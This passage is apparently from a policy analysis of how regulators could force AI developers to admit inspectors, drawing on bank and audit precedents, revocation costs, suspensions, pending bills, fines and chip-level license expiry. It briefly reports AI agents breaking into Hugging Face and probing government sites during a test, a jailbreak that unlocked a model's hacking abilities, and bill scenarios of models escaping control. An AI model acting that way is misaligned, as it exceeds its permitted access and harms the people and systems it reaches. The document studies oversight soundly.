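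| Was the sanction automatic? | No, Lawsky would decide | No, the SEC could settle | Yes, once inspectors had been shut out for three years |
| Could the firm go elsewhere? | Possibly, but not in 9 days | No, and Chinese law limited what it could hand over | Yes, many could list in Hong Kong |
| Result | Monitor and examiners on site | Some papers, no inspections | Inspections |

Lawsky's threat was believable partly because revoking the license would have harmed few New Yorkers. Standard Chartered's New York branch mostly cleared payments for foreign clients. A sudden halt to $190 billion a day in payments could have caused trouble elsewhere, but that was mainly a concern for federal and British officials. Governor Andrew Cuomo publicly praised the settlement, and the whole $340 million went into the state's general fund, as American Banker reported. In the TD Bank case, by contrast, federal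 prosecutors had to weigh harm to bystanders. C depends partly on whose losses an official has to answer for. The settlement money also suggests a less flattering reason for a state to threaten a license, which is to raise revenue.

A ban on Chinese shares would have cost American shareholders money, so low public cost cannot also explain that case. The three-year deadline reduced the cost by giving investors time to sell their shares or exchange them for ones listed in Hong Kong. A nine-day deadline would have caused a panic. Lawsky could set a short deadline because a bank's board can decide to settle in a week, while the Chinese government had to change a position it had held for more than a decade.

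A threat can be believed even when the official making it is free to back down. Lawsky could have relented at any time, but he had called the bank a "rogue institution" in a public order and defied the Treasury, and would have looked foolish accepting a $5 million fine. His conduct fits Schelling's advice to stake one's reputation on a threat. Congress followed Schelling more directly by taking the decision away from officials. The Act has no equivalent of the "public interest" tests in American licensing laws, so a company's lawyers could not argue hardship to the SEC. They could only hope that the PCAOB would find access complete, that the Chinese government would give way, or that Congress would repeal the law.

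The two threats against China's refusal differed mainly in whom they put pressure on. The SEC threatened the auditors, who could not open their files without their government's permission, and this put little pressure on a government that could expect the SEC to settle. A trading ban would have hurt some of China's best-known companies, and the government could prevent it by changing its mind. The lesson for other regulators is to find out who is keeping the inspectors out before choosing whom to threaten.

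These cases are a biased sample, because a successful threat ends in an announcement, while a failed one may never become public. A regulator would have no reason to publicize a private warning that failed to move a large firm. No large firm appears to have defied an open threat to its license over access without being penalized, but $500,000 was a very small penalty for the Chinese affiliates of the world's largest accounting networks.

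A firm that can leave a regulator's jurisdiction may prefer leaving to being inspected. Standard Chartered could have cleared its dollars through another bank or asked the Comptroller for a federal license, but it could hardly have done either within nine days while accused of deceiving its regulators. Chinese companies had more time. In August 2022, two weeks before the agreement on inspections, five state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would withdraw from the New York Stock Exchange. Once they had left, the PCAOB had no right to inspect their later audits.

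## What would be lost if a dominant AI firm lost its license

When New York threatened Standard Chartered's license in 2012, the bank stood to lose roughly $22 billion. A leading AI developer would stand to lose closer to $1.5 trillion, so even a tiny risk of losing its license ought to make it let inspectors in. But officials might not carry out the threat, depending on how badly losing the firm would hurt its customers, its suppliers and the government.

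The losses are easiest to estimate for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because it published a prospectus before going public in November 2026. Anthropic and its rivals don't need a federal license today, so the estimates assume that Congress creates one.

### What Anthropic would lose

Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price of $83 a share, counting shares not yet issued to people with a right to them, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reported a first-day close of just over $97, which implies about $1.75 trillion. Using the lower figure and assuming revocation wiped out the whole company, L is $1.5 trillion. If access cost Anthropic $1 billion, the threshold probability would be 0.07%, or one chance in 1,500. If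 inspectors uncovered something that cost it $50 billion, the threshold would still be only 3.3%.

These figures vary in reliability. The share price was new and reflects investors' guess about the future. Revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 47% more than in the second. Auditors must check the annual accounts in an American prospectus, but quarterly figures like this one are normally unaudited. The customer counts are Anthropic's own.

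Anthropic would keep its cash if it lost its license, but suppliers would claim that cash long before shareholders saw any. The company had $131.8 billion at the end of September and raised another $107.3 billion in November. It has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing.

Anthropic's cash matters more if the regulator only suspends the license. The company's commitments for the next 12 months come to $69.8 billion, less than a third of that cash. It could stop selling for a year and still pay its suppliers, whereas the owner of an idle reactor usually has no such reserve. Customers would leave during the suspension, but managers who expected officials to relent within weeks could wait.

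Anthropic's outside shareholders also have less influence than Standard Chartered's, who pressed the bank's managers to settle. Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes, and a trust elects four of the seven directors. Investors could sell their shares in a panic, but they could not vote the founders out.

### Training, internal use and sales

A license for AI could cover several activities, and the regulator would not have to revoke permission for all of them together.

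| Permission withdrawn | What the firm could still do | Loss to the firm | Immediate loss to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training new models | Sell access to existing models | Most of its expected growth | Little |
| Running models internally | Sell access, and do research with less help from its own models | Slower research and engineering | Little |
| Selling access | Train new models and use them in-house | Nearly all its revenue | The service, until customers switch |

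Losing permission to train would cost Anthropic a large part of L. Its $1.5 trillion value is about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, and it had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, so investors are mostly paying for models that do not exist yet. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's core plan is to use its models to build better ones, and it claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. A firm that could never train again would keep its customers only until other companies' models were clearly better.

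The public would hardly notice the loss at first. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It paused training again in September after its agents probed government websites, and customers kept the models they already had. OpenAI chose these pauses and expected to end them, so they are weak evidence about the effects of a permanent ban. But they show that a developer can stop training without shutting down its service.

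A ban on training therefore has the same attraction as a cap, because it hurts the firm much more than it hurts the public. But it is harder to enforce than a cap on aircraft, because the same chips can train a model or answer customers' questions, and a regulator shut out of the firm cannot easily tell which they are doing. The companies that rent out the chips might be able to help, if the law required them to report.

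A ban on selling access would idle a great many chips, and a firm that still had permission to train could use them to build a more capable model. The regulator might therefore speed up the firm's research just after losing sight of it. If officials ever revoked only part of an AI license, they would do better to revoke permission to train first.

The middle permission, for internal use, may matter most for safety and affect the public least. Developers use new models in their own research for weeks or months before releasing them to customers. Withdrawing that permission would slow the firm down without disrupting service to its customers, but only someone inside the company could tell whether it had obeyed.

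### The weights would still exist

Revoking an AI company's license would leave its models' weights intact. The weights of a large model would fit on a few storage drives, and the company would probably have copies in several data centers. The regulator could order the company to delete them, but it could not be sure that no copy survived, whereas anyone can see that a nuclear reactor has stopped. Deletion would also destroy what a successor operator needs.

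Nuclear regulators have faced a smaller version of this problem. J & L Engineering kept its radioactive gauges after the NRC revoked its license, and Indian Point's owner kept a license for Unit 1 partly because somebody had to look after the spent fuel. An AI regulator would want a similar arrangement, requiring a firm that could no longer train or sell models to keep guarding its weights and let inspectors check them. Otherwise, revoking the license would also end the firm's duty to give inspectors access, when it had unhappy staff and little left to lose.

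The firm might also try to keep operating abroad, but American officials have some power to prevent that. In June 2026 they barred foreigners everywhere from using two of Anthropic's models, and in November the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Anthropic also rents most of its computing from American companies, which would not want to break American law for it.

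The Chinese companies that left the New York Stock Exchange could list in Hong Kong instead. Anthropic would need another country with enough chips, electricity and customers, and a government willing to argue with Washington. Its engineers could move more easily than the company and would take their knowledge with them. A country that wanted an AI industry might value that knowledge more than the model weights, which would be out of date within a year or two.

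### What customers and suppliers would lose

Anthropic claimed more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the 12 months to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier. About 250 of them brought in $10 million or more. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, more than half of the Fortune 500 were in the $100,000 group.

Those numbers show how widely companies use Claude, but not how much they depend on it. A Fortune 500 company can spend $100,000 a year on something it would barely miss. The heaviest users probably depend on Claude much more. Five customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of roughly $1.7 billion each. A company spending that much has probably built its own products or much of its software development around Claude.

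OpenAI has many more individual users than Anthropic. It reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, though that figure is now over a year old. Closing ChatGPT would upset far more voters than closing Claude, even if businesses could replace ChatGPT as easily as Claude.

Customers could lose about $19 billion, by a very rough estimate in which everything except Anthropic's revenue is an assumption. In the third quarter they were paying Anthropic at a rate of about $68 billion a year. Suppose the service is worth twice that to them, so that they gain $68 billion a year after paying for it. If they all went without it for a month, they would lose a little under $6 billion. If they then spent a year with a rival that charged the same for a service worth 10% less, they would lose about $14 billion more.

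If rivals could take only half of the customers after a month, and the rest had to wait six months, the total loss would rise to about $33 billion. Either way, the loss is far below the $300 billion we assumed for revocation in the earlier example, and not much above the $20 billion that the public gained from it. On these numbers, p is low but not close to zero.

The sum leaves out people who are not customers, such as patients at a hospital whose software stops working. It also leaves out Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees, though most of them would find work quickly.

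If a dominant AI firm lost its license, its suppliers could lose large contracts. Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It also has large contracts with Google, Microsoft and two smaller firms, Nscale and Lambda. Amazon could survive losing a customer of this size, but a small cloud company that had borrowed to buy chips for Anthropic might not.

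Suppliers' losses would depend on what the next renter would pay. If computing is scarce, they could rent the chips to someone else within weeks at a similar price. If there is a glut and other contracts replaced only nine-tenths of the $895 billion, suppliers would lose about $90 billion, several times the customers' loss. Customers would lose more in a shortage, because rivals would find it harder to serve them. So whenever a regulator revoked the license, the losses would rarely be small for both groups or ruinous for both.

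### Could rivals take over the customers?

Rivals have models good enough to replace Claude for most purposes. According to thezvi, Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, then regained the lead with Claude Opus 5.5, which he expected to remain the best model at least until OpenAI's next models appeared. Losing and regaining the lead within months shows that Anthropic has close competitors. Boeing's customers, by contrast, have little choice but Airbus.

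Models whose weights anyone can download are another fallback. The research institute Epoch AI, which combines many test results into a single Capabilities Index, estimated in 2025 that the best of these open models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. Test scores somewhat overstate a model's usefulness to a business, which also needs reliability, security and technical support. But a company that lost Claude could probably return to roughly last year's quality without asking anyone's permission.

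Foreign customers would have a similar choice, and many of the strongest open models are Chinese. Some would switch to developers that American inspectors will never see. This is the most persuasive form of the argument about rivalry with China. The claim that the United States would fall behind is weaker, because several other American developers would still be working at the frontier.

Capacity is a harder problem than quality. In another invented example, three rivals are each as large as the firm that loses its license, and each has 15% of its chips to spare. Together they could take 45% of its customers right away, and the others would have to wait. Real rivals may have less to spare. When Anthropic brought back its Fable 5 model in July 2026, it let subscribers on most plans use the model for only half of their weekly allowance and charged extra after a week, which suggests that it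 was short of computing capacity.

However, revocation would free the chips Anthropic uses. Anthropic rents much of its computing capacity from Google and SpaceXAI, which sell rival models, and from Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's. These companies could use the chips to serve Anthropic's former customers, although engineers would need time to adapt each model to the chips. Rivals could also move chips from training to serving these customers.

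The contracts could delay the transfer of Anthropic's chips to other firms. Anthropic has agreed to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft for most of this capacity whether or not it uses it, so the companies would have to reach a deal with Anthropic or wait for a bankruptcy court before giving the chips to someone else. A firm without revenue would be eager to make a deal, unless it expected to win its license back on appeal. The regulator could shorten the wait by requiring such contracts to release the chips if the license is revoked.

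### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Governments have already interrupted AI services a few times, and these cases are better evidence of what would be lost than invented numbers. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, objecting that the company had no legal basis for training on the data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI cut off ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later.

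In return, OpenAI explained more fully how it used personal data, gave Europeans a form to object to the use of their data in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. The regulator obtained these concessions from a company that could have given up Italy without losing much. The concessions cost OpenAI little money, and none of them let an inspector into the company.

The effect of Italy's ChatGPT block on work is uncertain. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe. It found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools that get around blocks. A later version with more programmers found that less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code without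 ChatGPT, while experienced ones became slower at routine tasks. Either result suggests that a short interruption did little lasting harm, but companies had barely begun to build on these models in 2023.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small number of trusted partners. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the US government ordered it to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models, effective immediately. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality. The government lifted the controls 18 days later, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

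The government's order caused the suspension, although it covered only foreigners and Anthropic decided to cut off Americans too. The government acted because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against helping hackers. The two sides describe the danger very differently. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

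In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic maintained that the method had revealed only routine defensive work, and that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could reproduce the one working attack in the report. Anthropic benefits if this account is believed. It nevertheless trained a new filter that, by its own measure, blocked the method more than 99% of the time.

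The public lost little. Fable 5 was three days old, and Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* pointed out that companies whose software automatically adopted the newest model may have had some trouble. The firm's loss also seems to have been modest. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated that the end of the ban raised a pessimistic forecast of Anthropic's value from about $627 billion to $720 billion, while its middle forecast stayed near $1.1 trillion. Those figures come from a model, but Anthropic's revenue did grow by 47% in the quarter that began the day Fable 5 came back.

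Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted a request to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. The order followed, and the company then offered more cooperation than before. It promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to assign its own engineers to work with government testers, and to set aside computing for their research.

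The order was probably not the only reason Anthropic made its promises. Government testers had examined its models for nearly two years, and some of the promises only continued that work. The promises are all voluntary and concern finished models, so the government gained no right to enter Anthropic's offices or read its internal records. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and the risk of another sudden order would have worried investors.

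Still, an 18-day suspension of two models achieved more than any threat to a reactor's license has. Officials needed no hearing and, according to Anthropic, did not explain their security concern in the order. The case suggests that a regulator could credibly threaten a new model in its first days on sale, before customers depend on it. After that, carrying out the threat would do more harm to the public with each passing week.

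### The Pentagon's ban

Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. On March 3 the Defense Secretary barred the company's products from the department's supply chain under two laws meant to keep out risky suppliers, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Contractors may not use Claude in their work for the department, but other agencies may still buy it.

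In August a federal district court in California found the ban unlawful under one of the laws, which requires evidence that the supplier had a bad motive. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the ban under the other law. The majority read that law as requiring only that the Secretary act reasonably, and thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. It also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims.

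On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the full court has overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

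The ban is weak evidence that the state can do without the firm. The Pentagon had alternatives, having signed contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI as well as Anthropic in 2025, yet it was still removing Claude from its systems more than six months after the ban. An agency that chooses when to leave can move slowly, but it could not if the firm lost its license overnight.

The ban also failed to change Anthropic's position. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May, two months after the ban began, so it could evidently withstand losing one customer, even the American military. In the earlier model's terms, the sanction was certain but too small. A firm that resists this long over a principle might also resist inspectors if it objected to their demands on principle, though Anthropic has promised to admit outside evaluators.

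### Would officials dare?

One reason not to expect revocation is that President Donald Trump resists anything that might hinder the AI industry, which he sees as critical to global competition and the stock market, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). He prefers that companies police themselves. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but without the two-thirds majorities needed to override his veto, and his appointees would probably administer any license until he leaves office in January 2029.

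Financial markets give Trump another reason to hold back. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost roughly $1 trillion in value within days when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 over a scandal. The board said it did not intend to bring him back, but did so after Trump and his Vice President pressed its directors. Trump was also close to Huang, so the fall in the share price may not have been his main reason. But a president who steps in to save one executive's job would be under great pressure to save a company worth $1.5 trillion.

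Investors would lose less than it appears, because much of Anthropic's business would pass to other companies they own. Amazon and Google each held a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, but Google would gain customers for its own models. People who own whole-market funds would recover part of their loss on Anthropic through their shares in other companies. People with most of their savings in Anthropic would suffer most, including employees who may not sell most of their shares for months.

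The administration's actions in June are the best argument on the other side. Officials who oppose regulating AI took a leading developer's newest product off the market within three days of its release. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that they also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Their stated refusal to restrain the industry evidently has an exception for national security. Managers should therefore expect the government to suspend a new model if officials are frightened enough, but can still doubt that it would close a whole company for turning inspectors away.

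The threat of revocation works only if a firm expects to be left alone when it complies, and Anthropic's history with the administration calls that expectation into question. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that a California judge found the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. A developer on bad terms with the White House may expect punishment whether or not it admits inspectors, and one on good terms may expect protection even if it refuses. Both would then have less reason to admit inspectors, however much they stood to lose.

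## Sanctions for an AI firm that refuses inspectors

In December 2026 an American AI developer could turn away inspectors without breaking any federal law written for AI. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June, directs agencies to set up a framework that lets developers give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other partners. The order also rules out mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Tam's *United States*, a survey of the new rules for developers, also lists the White House Accord on Super Intelligence among the administration's voluntary measures.

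The companies' own promises have little legal force. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), Dario Amodei proposed in September that developers host embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, committed OpenAI to doing so. A company that later removed the evaluators would embarrass itself, and the FTC might call the broken promise deceptive, but no federal statute sets a penalty for breaking it.

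States have gone a little further. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois comes closest to requiring access, with yearly independent audits starting in 2028. State AI laws generally require reports and assessments, as Perez points out, and do not let officials halt a model.

Officials could still punish a refusal in other ways. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the June order against Fable 5 a "de facto licensing regime". But that regime has no written rules, and the government never published the order or stated its legal basis. A developer therefore cannot tell from the episode whether refusing inspectors would lead to another order.

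### Europe's fines

Under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, the European Commission can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models and, if those are not enough, access to the model, including its source code. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to fine companies that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a company to restrict sales of a model in Europe or withdraw it.

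At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate of about $68 billion a year, a fine of 3% would be about $2 billion, twice the $1 billion that access cost the firm in the earlier example. The maximum would be lower for now, because it is based on the previous year's revenue, when Anthropic was much smaller. The firm would also pay only once for each decision, so it would face no further fine until the Commission opened another case.

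The Commission may be more willing than Washington to order a withdrawal. Like New York's regulator in 2012, it is not accountable for most of the losses, which would fall on American shareholders and employees. European customers would lose the service but could switch to a rival. The threat's weakness is that a company might leave Europe, as OpenAI briefly left Italy. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so it is too early to judge how readily it will use them.

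### The bills before Congress

Of the proposals so far, the U.S. House bill *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to putting inspectors inside an American AI firm. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. Its heaviest duties would fall on companies with more than $5 billion in revenue that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

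Each of these companies would have to hire a private verification organization, licensed by the Commerce Department, and give it access to records, staff and systems on request. The verifier would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the department and the company at the same time, as TD Bank's consultant must. It would have to describe any material limit on its access. Government officials could read the reports and supporting papers but would not get an office at the company.

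A company that denied its verifier access would owe up to $1 million a day. The Attorney General would have to sue for the money and could also ask the court to order the company to comply. The court order is probably the stronger sanction, because judges can punish a company that ignores it for contempt, by repeatedly raising fines or jailing the people responsible.

The bill also requires large developers to register every year. Registration resembles a license because large developers may not build or run a frontier model without it. But the registration section requires only names, addresses, ownership information and a fee, and does not let the department reject a company for turning verifiers away. The penalty for operating unregistered is $10,000 a day.

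Stronger powers would apply in emergencies. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, sale or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning roughly a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90 days, with renewals on new findings. A court challenge would not pause the order, and the penalty for defying it would be up to $10 million a day.

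Refusing inspectors is not a ground for an emergency order, and it would make one harder to justify. The Secretary must have a basis for thinking the model dangerous, and the verifiers the company turned away are best placed to provide it. The bill would also make the emergency order procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed the bill, officials would have to follow that procedure to repeat the June order on that ground.

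The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) focuses more on stopping models than on inspecting companies. It would require developers above a certain size to be able to shut down their systems or face fines of up to $2 million a day. After certain incidents, such as a model escaping its developer's control, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to act, and a company that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

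Under this bill, inspectors enter only after a company confirms that it has carried out an order, to verify this. Like the bank examination law, the bill does not spell out the company's duty to let them in. At other times, the department could subpoena documents. Its emergency powers might also not cover trouble that begins in a laboratory, because the bill excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that OpenAI's agents were in an internal test when they broke into Hugging Face.

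The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would bar developers from releasing a powerful new model until they gave the National Security Agency (NSA) access to it. The NSA would have 30 days to examine the model and could take 30 more. According to MeriTalk, the company could release the model if the government missed its deadline. A company could exploit that rule by answering questions slowly, unless the review period began only when the NSA had everything it asked for.

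Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act goes furthest. It would require every AI company to hold a federal charter and renew it every ten years, and companies worth $1 billion or more would need theirs from Congress. Federal safety inspectors could order a company to trigger its emergency shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the proposal is a framework that has not yet been introduced as a bill, and that it does not define "AI company".

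None of these proposals was law at the start of December. The FRONTIER Act had been in House committees since July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026) and had gained 11 co-sponsors by mid-November (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes (Lau and colleagues). The main dispute concerns state laws. The original bill would stop states from adding their own audit rules for developers, while Trahan's new outline would keep state rules stricter than the federal ones.

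Ted Lieu, the kill switch bill's sponsor, wanted it passed before the old Congress ended on January 3, when all unfinished bills lapse. He joins the House Democratic leadership in January, so he should be able to revive it. Even if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in January 2027, the largest developers would probably not have to hire verifiers before the middle of 2028, because officials would first need to write rules and license the verifiers.

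### How much the fines would hurt

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged about $186 million a day. The table compares the highest daily fines in the two bills with that figure and with the hypothetical $1 billion cost of access.

| Offense | Maximum daily fine | Share of daily revenue | Cost of one year | Days until the total reaches $1bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating without registration (FRONTIER Act) | $10,000 | 0.005% | $3.7m | 100,000 |
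| Shutting out auditors or verifiers (FRONTIER Act) | $1m | 0.5% | $365m | 1,000 |
| Lacking a shutdown capability (Kill Switch Act) | $2m | 1.1% | $730m | 500 |
| Defying an emergency order (FRONTIER Act) | $10m | 5.4% | $3.7bn | 100 |
| Defying an emergency order (Kill Switch Act) | $20m | 10.7% | $7.3bn | 50 |

A company fined $1 million a day could refuse access for almost three years before the fines exceeded the cost of complying. The fines might be higher if a court counted withholding records, staff and systems as separate violations. If hiding what inspectors would find were worth $50 billion to the company, even a fine of $20 million a day would take nearly seven years to exceed that amount.

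The fines can also give a company with something to hide a financial reason to refuse inspection. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, and the company may then have to stop selling the model. The fine for keeping the verifier out is at most $1 million a day. If the model earns more than that, the company is better off financially refusing access, at least until a judge orders it to let the verifier in. Congress could remove this incentive by making the fine for refusing access at least as large as the loss from an emergency order.

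A fine tied to revenue would grow with the company. Europe's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, allows daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. For Anthropic that would be about $9.3 million a day, or $1 billion in three and a half months. At that rate, the fines would still take more than 14 years to exceed the value of a $50 billion secret.

Threatening managers personally may work better. The FRONTIER Act provides for up to 10 years in prison for willfully violating an emergency order. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and would allow up to 20 years in prison for reckless breaches of some provisions, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Jayapal's framework would make executives certify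 their company's safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. If they also had to certify that inspectors had received everything they asked for, an executive whose company had refused would have to either admit it or risk prosecution.

### A sanction ladder for AI firms

Fines alone seem too weak, and closing a dominant AI company would harm its customers. The regulatory record of reactors, banks and aircraft makers suggests several sanctions between fines and closure. The $3.1 billion in the table is based on the assumption that a hold would have cut the growth in Anthropic's third-quarter revenue from 47% to 20%.

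| Sanction | Loss to the firm | Cost to the public | How to check compliance | How fast it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily fine and court order | $365m a year at $1m a day | Almost none | Payments and court records | Months, after a lawsuit |
| Hold on the next release | Perhaps $3.1bn in a quarter | A wait for better models | See what is on sale | When the next model is ready |
| Limit on training compute | Much of its future growth | Little at first | Cloud companies' records | Months |
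| Limit on internal use or tool access | Slower research | Almost none | Logs inside the firm | Days, if the firm obeys |
| Suspension of one capability | From very little to a large share of revenue | Loss of that capability | Test accounts | Hours or days |
| Lapse of a short license | All revenue from the licensed activity | Loss of service until customers switch | Easy for sales, hard for training | On the expiry date |

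A hold on the next release is probably the best first step after a fine. Like the FAA's hold on Boeing's new aircraft, it leaves customers with what they already have. On the assumed figures, a hold would cost the company three times the $1 billion that access costs, so the company would do better to comply if it thought a hold was more than about 32% likely. Managers might well think it that likely, since OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request in the summer of 2026. Perez reports that OpenAI complied under protest, although the government's only leverage was voluntary agreements.

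A hold on new releases has two gaps. The company could sell a new model under an old name, so testers would need to regularly ask its public models the same questions and look for sudden changes in the answers. It could also keep using the unreleased model in its own research, where an uninspected model may be most dangerous.

A limit on training compute, the total calculation a company may use to build a new model, would affect the company further into the future. If a year's limit cost Anthropic a tenth of its $1.5 trillion value, the loss would be $150 billion. The expected loss would outweigh the value of a $50 billion secret if managers put the chance of the limit above one in three. To check compliance from outside, the regulator would have to rely on Anthropic's cloud suppliers, which know how many chips the company uses and how heavily. A developer with its own data centers would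 be much harder to monitor. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind anyone who knowingly helped a company break the order, which could include cloud suppliers. Perez also recommends emergency powers over the companies that supply the infrastructure.

Limits on internal use, including limits on tools such as web browsers and code execution, are a poor penalty for refusing access. A regulator can check them only from inside the firm, so a firm that has locked out inspectors can ignore them. A regulator could still make them a condition for ending a hold, once inspectors were back inside and could read the logs.

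A regulator that suspends a single capability can choose how severe the sanction is. Turning off a model's help with computer security would inconvenience some customers, but Anthropic could lose much of its business if the model could no longer write software. Testers with ordinary accounts could check whether the capability was off, although users may find ways around a block, as researchers did with Fable 5. The Kill Switch Act would have officials consider similar graduated measures, including slowing a system down or moving customers to an earlier version.

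These narrower measures work only if the company can apply them narrowly. The June order did not work, because Anthropic could not single out foreign users. Requiring companies to build finer controls in advance would reduce the harm to the public from a later sanction, which would make the threat of one more believable. Perez offers some evidence that such controls are often missing. In about 80% of 1,213 incidents of harm from AI, nobody stopped the system, and when the system acted on its own, the technical means to stop it were usually missing. Two language models classified the incidents, so the exact share is somewhat uncertain.

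Any sanction order should state what would end it, as the Peach Bottom order did. Only seven of the 40 AI laws and policies that Perez examined contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully specifies when it may start again. The FRONTIER Act would improve on this by requiring every emergency order to state the conditions for lifting it. An order against a firm that refuses inspectors would need only a short condition, such as the verifier certifying that it had seen everything it asked for.

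### Licenses that expire

The final sanction is to let a license expire. A ten-year charter like Jayapal's would put much less pressure on a company than the short licenses Uber held in London. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so a charter granted then would still have about five years left. A company could keep inspectors out for most of that time and invite them back before renewal. Congress would also have to vote on each large company's charter, so the company could lobby hundreds of politicians.

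A one-year license would work better, and the FRONTIER Act's annual registration could become one with small changes. Congress could make registration depend on the verifier's confirmation that it had received access, and could raise the $10,000 fine. Congress would also need to add an exception to section 558(c), so that an application without that confirmation would not keep an expiring registration in effect.

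The regulator might still renew the license of a firm it was afraid to close. Separate licenses for training and sales would help, because officials could let the training license lapse without stopping sales. Congress could remove the officials' choice, as it did with the automatic deadlines for Chinese auditors, but it would face enormous pressure to change the law if a deadline cut off millions of customers.

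Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose building the license's expiry date into the chips. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that could read all the data and instructions passing in and out of the chip. This processor could block large computations if the license had expired. It could also block the chip unless the owner installed a software update at regular intervals, such as every three months. If anyone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys, and it could also be set to destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

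Such chips would let a regulator check compliance from outside a locked building. If a company refused inspectors, the regulator could withhold the next license, and the chips would stop running large training jobs, with no need for anyone to enter the data center. The company could still answer customers' questions if the rules distinguished that from training.

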